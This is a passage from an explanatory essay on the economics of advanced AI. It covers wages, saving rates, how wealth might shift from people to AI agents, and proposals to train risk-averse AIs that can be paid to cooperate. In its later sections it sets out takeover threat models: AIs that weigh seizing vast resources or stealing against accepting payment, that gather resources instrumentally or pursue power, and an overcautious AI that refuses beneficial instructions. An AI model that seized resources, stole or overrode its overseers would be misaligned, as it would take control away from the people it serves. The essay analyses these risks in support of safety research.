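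People would become poor if a necessity such as food did not get cheaper. Restrepo acknowledges that his proof fails if land and energy are scarce, because workers in the zone without AI would compete with data centres for them. Noahpinion considers this competition the real economic danger of AI and favours some limit on data centres. Barnett (2025) warns in *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level* that wages might fall too low to live on, even though two centuries of automation have raised them. In Korinek's example with a fixed amount of land, wages cover only a sixth of what people need.

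Restrepo replies that AI would help expand the supply of land and energy. Even if it didn't, he argues, the total of wages and income from scarce resources would still rise, and "we own these other factors just as we own labor". This claim about ownership is true if AI is owned capital or if AI agents only earn pay. But if AI agents owned much of the land, they would receive part of the income that makes up for lower wages.

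### Work that people want from people

So far, buyers have cared only about the result of the work. For some things, such as a concert, it may matter that a person did it. The economist Philip Trammell asks how far this could support the labour share in Forethought's *Is labor a luxury in the long run?* (2026). He uses a simple formula for how satisfied someone is:

satisfaction = 10 × (1 − e^(−K)) + (1 − e^(−L))

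Machine-made goods can give each person up to 10 points of satisfaction and human services at most 1, so people could live well without any human services. Yet if the amount of machine-made goods each person consumes grows without limit while the amount of human services stays fixed, labour's share of income rises towards 100 percent.

As K grows, people spend a larger share of their budget on human services because another machine-made good eventually adds almost nothing. With L fixed at 1, that share is 9 percent when K is 1, 52 percent when K is 5 and 99 percent when K is 10. Human services are also a luxury at any given prices. Someone with a small enough budget buys only machine-made goods, and above that point the share spent on human services rises with the budget.

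Standard growth models tend to leave out this possibility because they treat consumer goods and new machines as one kind of output. As a result, labour stays important in these models only if machines can't build more machines without it.

Trammell nevertheless expects the labour share to fall towards zero, for several reasons:

- Human services will not be the only scarce things. Natural beaches and historical artefacts are scarce too, and countries at war or companies in court may spend ever more on machines to outdo each other.
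- Enjoying human services takes time. Even a free theatre ticket costs an evening, and people may have better ways to spend it once machine-made entertainment is good enough.
- Inventors keep finding new things to want. Coca-Cola Original had over half of US soda sales in 1940 and now has less than a fifth, because other companies kept developing new drinks.
- Some rich people will compete over who owns most rather than over who employs the most people. Two such investors could in principle push the labour share to zero.

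The history of new products is the most persuasive of these. An economist in Mongolia in the year 1000 might have predicted that people would eventually have enough horses, cheese and yurts and spend almost everything on songs, but people invented new things to buy, such as cars and smartphones. Trammell also cites Hubmer (2023), who found that richer Americans spend a larger share of their budgets on labour-intensive goods, but that the labour share still fell as the country became richer because new technology created new uses for capital.

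### When the buyers are AI agents

Trammell's formula describes people, and an AI agent's version might have no term for human services. An agent might value studying people or spending time with them, but only if its goals gave it a reason to. An agent that wanted to accumulate as much as possible would act like the investors who compete over wealth. Because it works at machine speed, an agent would also give up more work for each hour it spent with people.

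If AI agents bought nothing from people, human spending would limit the labour share. In the previous section's example, people's consumption was 2 percent of output by year 23 if AI workers kept their pay. Even if people spent all of that on one another's services, their wages could not exceed 2 percent of output. These wages would also only move money between people. A singer with no capital could earn a living from people who had some, but people as a group would have no more income.

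### Models in which people and AI agents stop trading

In the two trading models from the first section, *Artificial Superintelligence May be Useless* and *Adopting AI Technologies without Traps*, people buy nothing from AI agents because the money would never come back to them.

The first model has two agents, A and B, and a fixed amount of money. Each agent chooses what fraction to spend on the other's products in every period, and spends the rest on its own. A gets a units of satisfaction for each dollar it spends on its own products and b for each dollar it spends on B's. If A spends a fraction p of its money on B's products and B spends a fraction q on A's, A's average satisfaction in the long run is:

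q × (p × b + (1 − p) × a) / (p + q)

Suppose B spends all its money on A's products, so q is 1. If A buys nothing from B, it ends up with all the money and gets a. If A spends all its money on B's products, each agent holds half the money, and A gets b/2. A therefore buys from B only if b is at least twice a. If B spent only half its money on A's products, b would have to be at least three times a. The same applies to B, so the two trade only if trading at least doubles what each gets for a dollar. Even then, not trading remains an equilibrium, because neither agent gains by being the only one to buy from the other.

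The doubling arises because a dollar that A spends on its own products is available again after one period, while a dollar that goes to B takes at least two periods to return. A can therefore make only half as many purchases from B, so each has to be twice as good. Impatience barely lowers this requirement, since b still has to be 1.96 times a if A values each period 4 percent less than the one before. If B spent the money again within the same period, any b above a would be enough.

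With more agents, an agent can do better by buying from a seller that gives it less satisfaction per dollar. In one example, an agent gets 9.8 units of satisfaction per dollar from one seller and 1 from another, but spends everything on the second because that seller returns half its money each period and the first returns only 1 percent. The advantage is tiny, at 0.274 units per period compared with 0.271.

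The model then adds two AI agents and two people, and assumes that every buyer gets more per dollar from either AI agent than from either person. In every equilibrium, the AI agents buy nothing from people, so people buy nothing from the AI agents.

The follow-up drops the assumption that agents care only about the long-run average. In its example, one person can get a reward of 100 from the AI agent, but only once, or 5 every second step by trading with the other person. If γ is the value of a reward one step later relative to the same reward now, the second option is worth:

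5 / (1 − γ²)

This exceeds 100 only if γ is above about 0.975. If a step is a year, the person must be very patient, with a discount rate below 2.6 percent, but if a step is a day, almost anyone is patient enough.

Both models hold prices fixed, which matters more than patience. In them, an agent that collects all the money can enjoy twice as much of its own product as when it had half, even though it has no more time or machines to make it with. In a real economy, its prices would double instead. An agent limited by its capacity to produce would trade whenever it could get more by selling its product than by using it, which is the ordinary condition for comparative advantage. A person whose work gave an AI agent too little per dollar could also charge less, until the agent would rather buy the work than pay for the compute to replace it.

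The models are more relevant if people pay for AI services with land or company shares. Land can't be replaced the way a central bank can replace money that has stopped circulating. If AI agents kept the land and bought only from one another, people could not earn it back, and each payment in land would leave them with less to live on.

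## Who saves more, and how wealth divides in the long run

AI agents could come to own most of an economy simply by spending less than people do. Suppose people own 99 units of capital and AI agents own 1. Every unit earns 10 percent a year, and nobody has any other income. People spend 4 percent of their wealth each year and AI agents spend 1 percent, so human wealth grows by 6 percent a year and AI wealth by 9 percent.

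AI agents overtake people after about 153 years, by which time human wealth has grown about 9,700-fold:

| Years | Human wealth, compared with the start | Human wealth share | Human consumption share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | the same | 99% | 99.7% |
| 50 | 20 times | 96% | 99% |
| 100 | 403 times | 83% | 95% |
| 153 | 9,700 times | 50% | 80% |
| 200 | 163,000 times | 20% | 50% |
| 300 | 66 million times | 1% | 5% |

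When people own half of all wealth, they still account for 80 percent of consumption, because they spend four times as large a fraction of their wealth as AI agents do.

The date of overtaking depends on the starting lead and on the gap between the two growth rates:

years until AI agents overtake = ln(human wealth ÷ AI wealth at the start) ÷ gap

Here ln is the natural logarithm. ln(99) is about 4.6, and dividing it by 0.03 gives 153 years. Because of the logarithm, even a very large lead adds little time. If AI agents started with a tenth as much wealth, they would need 230 years instead of 153. If the gap were 1 percentage point instead of 3, they would need 460 years.

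The return on capital does not appear in the formula, since both sides earn it, but it determines how well off people are. With a return of 5 percent, human wealth would grow less than fivefold in 153 years. With a return of 3 percent, people would spend more than they earned and lose 78 percent of their wealth over the same period. Their share would be 50 percent in all three cases.

People could keep their 99 percent by also spending only 1 percent of their wealth. They would have to cut their consumption by three quarters immediately, and it would take 46 years to return to the level it would otherwise have reached by then. Preventing such a slow fall in their share may not seem worth that sacrifice, particularly as AI pay halved the human share in only 7 years in the earlier worked example.

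The table describes people as a group. According to *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, people who own capital will still receive a significant income after wages disappear, but they may be only a small fraction of humanity.

### Ramsey's conjecture

In the example, capital earns 10 percent no matter how much of it there is. Ramsey (1928), in *A Mathematical Theory of Saving*, considered an economy where each extra unit of capital earns less than the last. Families live forever, the amount of labour is constant, and some families discount the future more than others. A family saves when the interest rate is above its discount rate and spends down its wealth when the interest rate is below it.

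Ramsey concluded that such a society would settle into two classes, "the thrifty enjoying bliss and the improvident at the subsistence level". Bliss meant the greatest possible satisfaction, which Ramsey assumed a finite income could give every family. Thrifty families therefore stopped accumulating once they reached it, and several of them could share the capital.

Becker (1980), in *On the Long-Run Steady State in a Simple Dynamic Model of Equilibrium*, proved a harsher version in which households always want more and cannot borrow. Only one division of wealth can then stay the same from year to year. The most patient household owns all the capital, and everyone else lives on wages. The condition behind this result is:

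return on capital − depreciation = discount rate of the most patient household

Suppose AI agents have a discount rate of 1 percent and people have one of 4 percent. When capital earns 6 percent after depreciation, both groups save. Their saving adds capital, which lowers the return, and once the return drops below 4 percent people start selling. AI agents keep buying until the return reaches 1 percent, which is too low for people to want to hold capital.

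With the textbook preferences described in the first section, people without wages spend a fraction of their wealth each year equal to their discount rate. At a return of 1 percent, they would lose 3 percent of their wealth a year, or half of it every 23 years. The gap is 3 points, as in the table, but here people become poorer in absolute terms, because an economy in which capital earns less and less eventually stops growing.

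Wages make a large difference to this outcome. In Becker's model, the AI agents' saving would raise human wages even as people sold their last shares. But that would not help people much if AI could do nearly all work for less.

They could also lose their wages to lenders. Mitra and Sorger (2013), in *On Ramsey's conjecture*, recount a result by Bewley (1982) for an economy in which households can borrow against future income. After some time, every household except the most patient has already spent all the wages it will ever earn and consumes nothing. Ramsey expected impatient people to borrow until they could barely survive after paying the interest. A law that stopped people from pledging distant future income would leave them with at least their wages.

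Becker's result describes a possible steady state for wealth but doesn't show whether the economy reaches it. Mitra and Sorger proved that it does if households adjust their saving continuously, and that the most patient household then owns everything after a finite time. If households instead decide once per period, the economy may cycle or behave chaotically for ever, and in one example the most patient household repeatedly runs out of capital. So the prediction is less robust than its fame suggests. It could also take a very long time to come true. Ramsey thought an economy might need centuries to reach equilibrium.

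### Patient people and their heirs

In these models, wealth eventually goes to the most patient savers, and a group's average patience hardly matters. Suppose 1 percent of human wealth in the 99-to-1 example belongs to a few families who spend only 1 percent of their wealth a year. They start with 0.99 units, almost as much as the AI agents, and their wealth grows just as fast. The human share of wealth then never falls below 49.7 percent, but nearly all human wealth ends up with these families. This is an extreme case of what Trammell and Patel expect if the rich save more than everyone else.

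The same goes for AI agents. An agent that expects a newer model to replace it within a year has good reason to spend whatever it has. Suppose such agents own nine tenths of AI wealth and spend 6 percent of their wealth a year, while more patient agents own the rest and spend 1 percent. The patient agents' wealth still overtakes people's after 230 years. In the very long run, the division of wealth therefore depends only on whether some AI agents with property are more patient than any person.

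Families have trouble staying patient for that long. In a model by Andolfatto and Redekop (1998), some people die each period and leave their wealth to descendants whose patience is random. Patient people are richer on average, but no family ends up with everything, because an impatient heir eventually spends the fortune. Ramsey had also considered people who care nothing for their heirs. They start and end their working lives without capital, and the patient ones save for later in life. Each group of savers then holds a constant amount of capital, so the most patient do not own a growing share.

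These mechanisms protect impatient people from patient people. They assume that each generation earns something to save from. They would help less against an AI agent that doesn't age and can hand its wealth to a copy of itself with the same patience. The closest human equivalent is a trust that may spend only 1 percent of its assets a year and whose beneficiaries can never change the rules.

### Accurate forecasts

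Households in Becker's model know what will happen. *If You're so Smart, why Aren't You Rich?* (Blume and Easley, 2006) studies consumers who disagree about an uncertain future. It shows that in any Pareto efficient outcome, whether a consumer survives in the long run or their consumption falls toward zero depends only on discount rates and beliefs, not on how much they dislike risk. The result applies to complete markets, where everyone can insure against or bet on any event, because such markets have Pareto efficient outcomes.

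More accurate beliefs can raise a group's share of wealth over time, just as saving more can. Suppose that each year a new type of chip is equally likely to succeed or fail. AI agents know this, but people think the chance of success is 60 percent. Both have textbook preferences and spend the same fraction of their wealth. People bet on success, and AI agents bet against it.

In a year when the chip succeeds, human wealth rises by a factor of 0.6 ÷ 0.5 = 1.2 relative to AI wealth. When it fails, the factor is 0.4 ÷ 0.5 = 0.8. One good year and one bad year give 1.2 × 0.8 = 0.96, so people lose 4 percent relative to AIs in two years, or about 2 percent a year. Their optimism lowers their relative wealth as fast as spending another 2 percent of their wealth each year would. At that rate, if people started with 99 times as much wealth as AIs, the two would be equal in about 225 years. If people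 believed the chance of success was 70 percent, they would lose almost 9 percent a year.

Blume and Easley found that, all else equal, markets favour consumers who update their beliefs by the rules of probability, provided they did not rule out the truth from the start. Among these consumers, markets favour those with fewer unknowns to learn. A very patient consumer can still survive despite making worse forecasts than an impatient one. In a follow-up, they showed that their earlier conditions are necessary for survival but not sufficient.

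The result can fail in real markets because they are incomplete. For example, nobody can buy insurance against every consequence of AI. Someone who wrongly expects a disaster and can't insure against it may save so much as a precaution that their wealth outgrows that of better-informed agents. A person who never bets on chips also loses nothing by being wrong about them. People would therefore lose most from AI agents' better forecasts in an economy with many ways to bet, unless they got their own forecasts from AI too.

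### When all output is reinvested

In the late 1930s, the mathematician John von Neumann published a simple model of the fastest possible economic growth. In the model, every production process turns one set of goods into another, and the economy reinvests everything it produces. *Von Neumann's growth model* (2012) reports a suggestion that chemical reactors inspired the model, since von Neumann had trained in chemical engineering.

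*The AI Industrial Explosion* calculates this maximum growth rate for an economy without human workers. It uses US government tables of what 398 industries buy from one another, how much equipment they need and how fast that equipment wears out. The calculation assumes that robots costing $30,000 each and rented computing power replace the workers, and that technology otherwise stays the same. After allowing for construction delays and poorer ores, the economy would grow by 59 percent a year if factories ran as they would in a national emergency and by 95 percent if they never stopped. At these continuously compounded rates, it would double every 14 or 9 months, respectively.

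In a von Neumann economy, the interest rate equals the growth rate. Suppose a balanced collection of machines and materials can grow into 1.5 such collections in a year. An owner would not lend it for less than 50 percent interest, because using it directly yields that much, and no borrower could afford to pay more. Because the owners reinvest everything, the economy also grows by 50 percent.

Anyone who spends part of their wealth must then fall behind by exactly the amount they spend:

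growth of human wealth = interest rate − 0.04 = growth of the economy − 0.04

If people start with 99 percent of the wealth, AI agents who reinvest everything need 115 years to overtake them. Later, once people own so little that their spending hardly slows the economy, the human share shrinks by 4 percent a year, so it halves every 17 years.

Faster growth does not change this rate of decline, as long as people earn the same interest as everyone else. In an economy that grew by 59 percent a year, total wealth would increase tenfold in about four years. If people began with 10 percent of it, they would still own almost 9 percent at the end and be more than eight times as rich.

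However, people may not keep their spending at 4 percent when interest rates are that high. Someone who will soon be much richer has less reason to save. In the standard formula that *The AI Industrial Explosion* uses, consumption grows at this rate:

growth of consumption = (interest rate − discount rate) ÷ η

The number η (eta) measures how quickly extra consumption loses its value, and is 1 in the textbook version. A survey of more than 200 economists by Drupp and colleagues (2018) found that 1 was the most common answer and 1.35 the average. With an η of 1.35, a discount rate of 4 percent and an interest rate of 59 percent, people would increase their consumption by 41 percent and spend 18 percent of their wealth each year. Their share would halve in less than four years instead of 17, even though they would be just as patient as before.

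Competition might instead push people to save more. *The AI Industrial Explosion* gives the example of two equally sized countries that can each grow by up to 80 percent a year. If one saves everything and the other saves half, the first produces about twice as much after two years. A government worried about its rival would therefore have a strong reason to limit consumption.

Growth this fast could not last long with present methods. The same analysis estimates that quadrupling the capital stock would largely exhaust the world's oil, and that at ten times the present size, copper mines would be close to ore grades at which extraction becomes vastly more expensive. It also lists substitutes, such as aluminium for copper in most wiring. If substitutes ran out, the return on capital would fall, and people's wealth, as well as their share of the total, could start to shrink, as in Becker's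 model.

### Whether people would earn the same return

The models so far assume that every owner earns the same return. In *Capital Ownership Will Not Prevent Human Disempowerment* (2024), Millidge argues that people would earn lower returns than AI agents, and compares people to the landed aristocracy before the Industrial Revolution. Aristocrats owned most capital and controlled politics, and industry needed huge investments. Yet they lost their dominant position within one or two centuries, even in countries without a violent revolution.

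Part of the explanation is that the form of capital changed. Wealth had been mainly farmland, but most of the growth was in factories, railways and canals, which new people built. An aristocrat could in theory have bought a share of everything, but even today an index fund (which holds shares in all the companies on a list) covers mostly established firms, and nobody can buy a share of every start-up. The best new businesses may also need very little outside money. Many early industrialists began with a small loan and one factory, then paid for the next from their profits.

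Millidge's other explanation is that investors may not know how much a business will earn. A feudal landlord knew what a field would yield and could take nearly all of the surplus as rent, but did not know how much a factory on that field would earn, so the industrialist paid an ordinary rent and kept the rest. People who lend to AI agents in industries they don't understand might be in the same position. The agents could then keep some of the surplus and build up their own savings, even if people owned all the capital at the start.

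Millidge claims that if even 1 percent of value goes to newcomers in each round of growth, the original owners' share shrinks towards zero. This is true, but how fast it shrinks depends on the newcomers' percentage. Suppose newcomers get a fixed fraction of all new wealth, and existing owners divide the rest in proportion to what they have. The economy then has to double 100 times before the original owners' share falls to half if newcomers get 1 percent, and ten times if they get 10 percent. Millidge thinks that incumbents today probably capture less than half of new value. If they captured exactly half, the original owners' share would fall to half after two doublings, and they would be twice as rich by then.

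Fast growth speeds up the decline here, unlike in the von Neumann economy, because the leak is a fraction of growth. Millidge expects the transition to take many decades or even centuries, and thinks people would probably live much better than they do now. The most extreme version of unequal returns is the dual economy of Growiec and colleagues, where the human part stagnates.

The aristocracy is a disputed example. In a reply to Millidge's essay, one reader pointed out that the heirs of European nobles are still very rich on average. Others answered that this counts only the families that kept their titles and land, and leaves out families such as the French royals. Eighteenth-century Europe had perhaps 3 to 4 million nobles among 170 to 190 million people, and far fewer people live on inherited land today. It is unclear from this exchange what happened to the typical noble family's wealth.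 Nobles also lost many estates to land reform and confiscation, and those losses are weak evidence about returns on investment.

A stronger objection is that AI systems could invest on people's behalf. One reader argued that people would keep most capital if developers could make AI systems loyal without making them less competitive, at least if there was no violence. Owners would then know as much as any rival. It would be like an industrial revolution in which aristocrats held some share of the capital and the same share of industrialists and workers were devoted to making them richer.

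This would also solve the problem of start-ups that need no outside money, since a loyal AI system could found such companies itself. Small imperfections would be tolerable. Suppose loyal systems earned 9 percent a year, self-owned ones earned 10, and everyone spent the same fraction of their wealth. If people began with 99 times as much wealth as self-owned systems, they would stay ahead for 460 years. If people also spent 3 percentage points more of their wealth each year than AI agents did, they would stay ahead for 115 years. These figures are averages, and people's wealth could differ greatly if only the rich could afford the best systems.

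All of these calculations assume that some AI agents keep what they earn. Millidge wants to prevent AI systems from supporting and copying themselves independently, and sees little commercial reason to build such systems, because customers prefer tools that follow instructions. One reader disagreed, arguing that an employee who can pursue long-term goals is worth more than one who can't. But an employer can want that ability without wanting the employee to own the company, so commercial demand for long-term planning doesn't by itself create AI agents with savings.

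## Whether AI agents' wants have a limit

The examples so far mostly assume that an AI agent spends a fixed fraction of its wealth, so it spends twice as much when it is twice as rich. Its wants might instead have a limit. Economists call preferences satiable if a finite amount of goods can fully meet them, and unbounded if more is always better.

They describe the difference with a utility function, which gives higher numbers to outcomes the agent prefers. Here are three simple ones, where c is what the agent spends in a year:

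- Capped: utility equals c up to $40,000 and stays the same above that.
- Logarithmic: utility equals ln(c), so each doubling of spending adds the same amount. This is the textbook version used in earlier sections.
- Linear: utility equals c, so the millionth dollar adds as much as the first.

Suppose capital earns 10 percent a year and the agent's discount rate is 4 percent. In the first year, it would spend:

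| Wealth | Capped | Logarithmic | Linear |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1 million | $40,000 | $40,000 | nothing |
| $10 million | $40,000 | $400,000 | nothing |
| $100 million | $40,000 | $4 million | nothing |

The linear agent spends nothing because each dollar it saves becomes $1.10 a year later, which it prefers to a dollar now. It keeps postponing spending as long as the return stays above 4 percent, so it behaves like the investors in von Neumann's model who reinvest everything. If the return fell below 4 percent, it would spend all its wealth at once.

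An AI agent whose wants have a limit eventually stops consuming more, but its wealth can keep growing. In the previous section's example, people began with 99 units of capital and AI agents with 1. If the AI agents spent a fixed 0.04 units a year and reinvested the rest, they would own more than people after about 128 years, although people would by then consume more than 2,000 times as much as at the start. The AI agents need only 0.4 units of capital to pay for their wants forever. They could give away the other 0.6 at the start and still consume all they want, but their preferences give them no reason to.

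### What copying does to a limit

Suppose the world consumes $100 trillion of goods a year, and a billion AI agents each want $10,000 worth. They take 10 percent of the total. If total consumption grows by 10 percent a year and the number of agents stays the same, their share falls below 0.1 percent within 50 years.

If their number doubles every year instead, their combined wants will equal everything the world consumes in less than four years. Even if each wanted only $40 a year, this would take 13 years. The size of the cap therefore matters less than whether the agents multiply faster than the economy grows.

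The number of agents could double every year only if chip production kept up or each chip could run more agents each year. If their number grew by 10 percent a year, as fast as the economy, their share would stay at 10 percent.

Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn (2020), in *Public Policy and Superintelligent AI*, warn that incomes could fall abruptly to subsistence level if digital minds can multiply without limit. Many countries support children whose parents can't, but those countries would soon run out of money if anyone could create any number of children. One remedy they mention is to require anyone who creates a digital mind to set aside enough money to support it. In the example, the creator would set aside $100,000 for each agent with wants of $10,000 a year. They would also allow some "free" copies, as long as the population grew no faster than the economy.

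Copying an AI agent doesn't always add new wants. A million copies that each want $10,000 for themselves want $10 billion in total. But if they all want the same telescope built, one telescope satisfies them all.

### An agent's own needs, its goals and its reserves

An AI agent might need very little for itself and still want an unlimited amount of something else. In Korinek's terms, a limit on an agent's own consumption doesn't limit what it absorbs. Kulveit's example is a foundation for advancing science. The AI systems that run it use only some computing power, but there is always more research to pay for. Some research goals can be completed, however. An agent that wanted only to prove a particular theorem would have no further use for its money once it had a proof, whereas one that wanted "more science" would spend whatever it had.

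An agent may also want wealth only as a means. One that wants to spend $40,000 a year forever needs $400,000 if capital always earns 10 percent. If it fears that the return could fall to 1 percent, it needs $4 million, although its wants are the same. *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals*, by Benson-Tilsen and Soares, gives mathematical models of Omohundro's argument that AI systems with many different goals would gather resources.

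A reserve of this kind is finite, but an agent that expects a fight with a rival may need more than the rival has. If the rival reasons the same way, no fixed amount is enough for either. Limited wants therefore protect people less in an economy where AI agents expect conflict.

### When the owners have had enough

If the owners of an economy have all they want, they may not buy more. In *Can advanced AI lead to negative economic growth?*, Imas gives the example of an island where 100 workers catch fish and pick coconuts using equipment owned by 10 people. Each owner eats 10 fish and 10 coconuts a day and wants no more. Machines then take over all the work, so the workers lose their wages and can't buy anything. The machines could produce 10,000 units a day, but the owners want only 200, so most of the machines stand idle.

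Imas also gives a model in which total spending determines output:

output = baseline spending ÷ (1 − fraction of extra income that people spend)

Suppose workers spend 90 percent of any extra income and owners spend 20 percent. With a labour share of 60 percent, the average share spent is 62 percent. Baseline spending, which doesn't depend on income, is 38, so output is 38 ÷ (1 − 0.62) = 100. AI then cuts the labour share to 5 percent, which lowers the average share spent to 23.5 percent. Prices fall by 30 percent, but people already have most of what they want, so baseline spending rises only to 40. Output falls to 40 ÷ (1 − 0.235), or about 52. Baseline spending would have to roughly double from 38 to keep output at 100.

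This version assumes that nobody invests. Normally, extra saving would lower interest rates until firms borrowed and invested the money. Imas therefore adds investment but assumes that interest rates can't fall far enough for this to happen. Investment would have to rise from 15 to more than 50 percent of output to keep output at 100, but it doesn't, and output falls to about 37.

Imas thinks advanced AI will probably not shrink the economy. For it to shrink, the labour share would have to collapse and rich owners would have to stop wanting new things, but Imas and Trammell both argue that people keep finding new things to want. Governments would probably also step in before output fell, for example by giving everyone a stake in a public investment fund.

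The essay is about human owners. If ten AI agents owned the island and each wanted only 20 units of electricity a day, most machines would also stand idle, and no person would get any of the remaining output. But AI agents with unbounded goals would keep buying chips, power and research, so demand would not fall short. People could still go hungry, as in Korinek's economy without people. The essay's result applies to AI owners only if they have met both their needs and their goals, and neither invest nor copy themselves.

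Such owners would lose almost nothing by letting people use the idle machines. Bostrom and colleagues make a similar point about "resource-satiable" values, which limited resources can satisfy. They calculate that 5 percent of world output could pay everyone $40,000 a year once the economy was 50 to 75 times as large as in 2017. Whoever controlled such an economy would need to care about people only a little to pay for this, though an owner who didn't care at all might pay nothing. Bostrom and colleagues use the idea to argue for sharing resources among competing values, not to propose what AI systems should want.

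### Building AI systems that want little

In *Omohundro's "basic AI drives" and catastrophic risks*, Shulman (2010) suggested that developers who can't make AI systems reliably safe could still reduce the danger by building systems whose demands take few resources to satisfy.

In *Risk-averse preferences as an AGI safety technique*, a talk based on joint work with Shulman, Salamon imagines an AI that wants the universe to contain as many copies of some genome as possible, up to a limit of n. If n is small, the AI prefers a trillionth of the universe for certain to a 10 percent chance of all of it, because a trillionth is enough to hold n copies. If n is as many copies as the universe can hold, the AI prefers the 10 percent chance.

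If n is much larger still, the AI's best hope may be that unknown physics gives access to vastly more resources. It would then spend what it has on physics experiments, but having a thousand times as much of the universe might not make it a thousand times as likely to succeed. Salamon takes this as some evidence that most possible AI systems would value additional resources less and less. This evidence applies only weakly to real systems, because developers don't pick goals at random.

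Forethought's *Risk-Averse AIs* (2026), by Thornley and MacAskill, develops the idea in detail. They want companies to train AI systems to value each extra dollar less than the last, so that a system would take $40 for certain over an even chance of $100 or nothing. Their main example is:

utility = 1 − e^(−0.01w)

Here w is the AI's wealth in dollars, including the present value of its future pay. Utility rises quickly at first, then levels off just below 1. The AI always prefers more money, so its wants are not satiable in the strict sense, but $800 gives it 99.97 percent of the utility it could get from the whole universe.

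To compare this with the other functions, suppose an AI agent has $1,000 and could try to seize $1,000 trillion. It expects to succeed half the time and to keep its $1,000 if it fails. To make it cooperate instead, people would have to offer:

| Utility of wealth | If the AI is certain they will pay | If it thinks they will pay with 51 percent probability |
|---|---|---|
| Levels off | $69 | $394 |
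| Logarithmic | $1 billion | $580 trillion |
| Linear | $500 trillion | $980 trillion |

Logarithmic preferences are also risk-averse, but they help only if the AI trusts people almost completely. Going from $1,000 to $1,000 trillion takes about 40 doublings, and a logarithmic agent values each one equally. An agent whose utility levels off hardly cares how large the payoff is, so it chooses whichever option is more likely to give it a few hundred dollars.

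The $394 is a present value, which Thornley and MacAskill convert to a daily wage of about 10 cents using a discount rate of 10 percent. They also consider an AI that is 10,000 times less risk-averse, which would need about $1,000 a day. They think even that might be affordable, because a day of work by a superintelligent system would be worth much more.

The total cost depends on whether copies care which of them gets the money. If they don't, a total of 10 cents a day satisfies all of them. If each cares only about its own pay, giving a billion copies 10 cents a day each costs about $37 billion a year. Thornley and MacAskill recommend paying each copy, to be safe in either case.

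### Where modest aims might fail

The proposal works only if the AI considers payment more likely than a successful takeover. Salamon had already pointed out that people might break their promises or society might become too unstable to keep them, and that a powerful enough AI would be nearly sure of success. Larger payments help very little. If an AI thinks it has a 52 percent chance of taking over and a 51 percent chance of being paid, no sum is enough. Thornley and MacAskill accept this and hope mainly to make deals with earlier, weaker systems, for example by paying them to reveal goals their developers didn't intend or to help make later systems safe.

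In a comment on Forethought's newsletter, a reader worried that the plan would remove "warning shots", since an AI would rebel only once nobody could stop it. The reply was that an AI that revealed such goals in exchange for payment would give the same warning without the damage. But that warning depends on some AI accepting the offer, whereas a failed rebellion would be visible anyway.

Too much risk aversion causes a different problem. An AI that values its first few dollars above almost everything else would rather steal $10 with a 99 percent chance of success than work for $394 that it might not receive. An AI like the one in Thornley and MacAskill's main example would choose to work.

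Thornley and MacAskill's formula also makes losses matter far more than gains. They imagine an AI that uses it to value blue paperclips, which it likes, and red ones, which it hates. The AI would give up a near-certainty of any number of blue paperclips to avoid a 1 in 100 million chance of 2,000 red ones. An AI that valued human welfare this way might refuse very beneficial instructions because of a tiny risk, or even try to wipe out humanity to prevent a worse fate. Thornley and MacAskill therefore advise against combining such preferences with the goal of maximising welfare.

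Payment also works best when people can judge the result, because an AI that works only for money has no reason to do better work than its employer can check. This is a problem for AI safety research. Thornley and MacAskill suggest paying later, once people can assess the work. If that took five years, the AI in the table would need about $633 instead of $394.

AI agents could also save what they earn. Thornley and MacAskill reply that such small sums add little to an AI's power and that very cautious agents would avoid risky investments. But in a fast-growing economy, safe investments might also pay well. At a return of 10 percent, 10 cents saved each day grows to about $42,000 after 50 years, or $42 trillion for a billion copies. If the world's yearly consumption had grown at the same rate from $100 trillion, those savings would be less than half a percent of it. The savings become a danger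 mainly if the number of copies also grows quickly.

Redwood Research's *The case for satiating cheaply-satisfied AI preferences* (2026) instead considers wants that AI systems may acquire by accident, such as a desire for high scores on their tasks. It compares them to hunger, which good people feel too, but which leads people to steal if they can't get food honestly. A developer could therefore give an AI the score it wants unless the AI is caught doing something dangerous. This is much cheaper than sharing the economy's output with AI systems, and it doesn't give them a right to own property.

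Satisfying an AI's easily satisfied wants could also backfire. If those wants made up 90 percent of its motivation and a desire for power made up the other 10 percent, satisfying them would leave mainly the desire for power to guide its actions, though it would still fear losing its reward if caught. Redwood Research concludes that developers should first be fairly confident that an AI has no such ambitions, which is harder to establish than whether it likes high scores.

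### What current models seem to prefer

Hadfield and Koh cite Mazeika and colleagues (2025) among several experiments in which language models behaved much like the agents in economics textbooks, including in choices about risk and time. But they consider the evidence insufficient and point to Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025), who dispute that models have stable preferences that developers can steer. Both findings could be right if a model's answers are consistent within one set of questions but change when someone asks the questions differently. An AI agent with preferences like that would have no fixed limit to its wants, or a different limit in each conversation.

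More recent studies have looked at attitudes to risk, which matter most for Thornley and MacAskill's proposal. *Some Large Language Models Exhibit Consistent Risk Attitudes* (2026) measured how strongly models' decisions respond to growing danger and how cautious or bold each model is. It found that some models' attitudes to risk are consistent.

*Benchmarking AI risk behaviors* (November 2026) compared four frontier models with two smaller ones, Qwen3 8B and Llama 4 Maverick. It measured the risk premium, which is the share of a gamble's average value that a model gives up to avoid the risk. The premium rose from about 5 percent at the lowest stakes to roughly 15 percent at $10 million for Claude Opus 5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash, and from 10 to 24 percent for Claude Sonnet 5. The two smaller models were nearly risk-neutral at all stakes. The frontier models may be copying human caution from their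 training data, or later training may have made them more careful when more is at stake.

The proposal requires caution that grows with the stakes, and these models show far too little of it. With a premium of 15 percent, a model would accept $4.25 million for certain in place of a coin toss for $10 million. If an AI's utility levelled off at the rate this implies, stopping it from trying a takeover that it expected to succeed half the time would take an offer of about $65 million, instead of $394, with a 51 percent chance of payment. The estimate is rough because the formula implies almost no caution at low stakes, where the models do show some.

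Developers can train models to be more cautious. Thornley and MacAskill cite an experiment by Betley and colleagues (2025) in which 32 training examples were enough to make GPT-4o choose cautiously between gambles. This is encouraging for developers who want to instil modest aims, but it also suggests that later training could easily remove them. In early experiments by Zhang and colleagues (2026), which Thornley also worked on, caution that models had learned at low stakes carried over substantially, though imperfectly, to astronomically high stakes.

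*Character Training for Risk-Averse Agents* (2026) trained models with 9 to 31 billion parameters to take on a cautious character. The caution carried over to unfamiliar situations, and the amount of training text mattered most. It is still unclear whether the resulting preferences are coherent enough for people to buy the models' cooperation.

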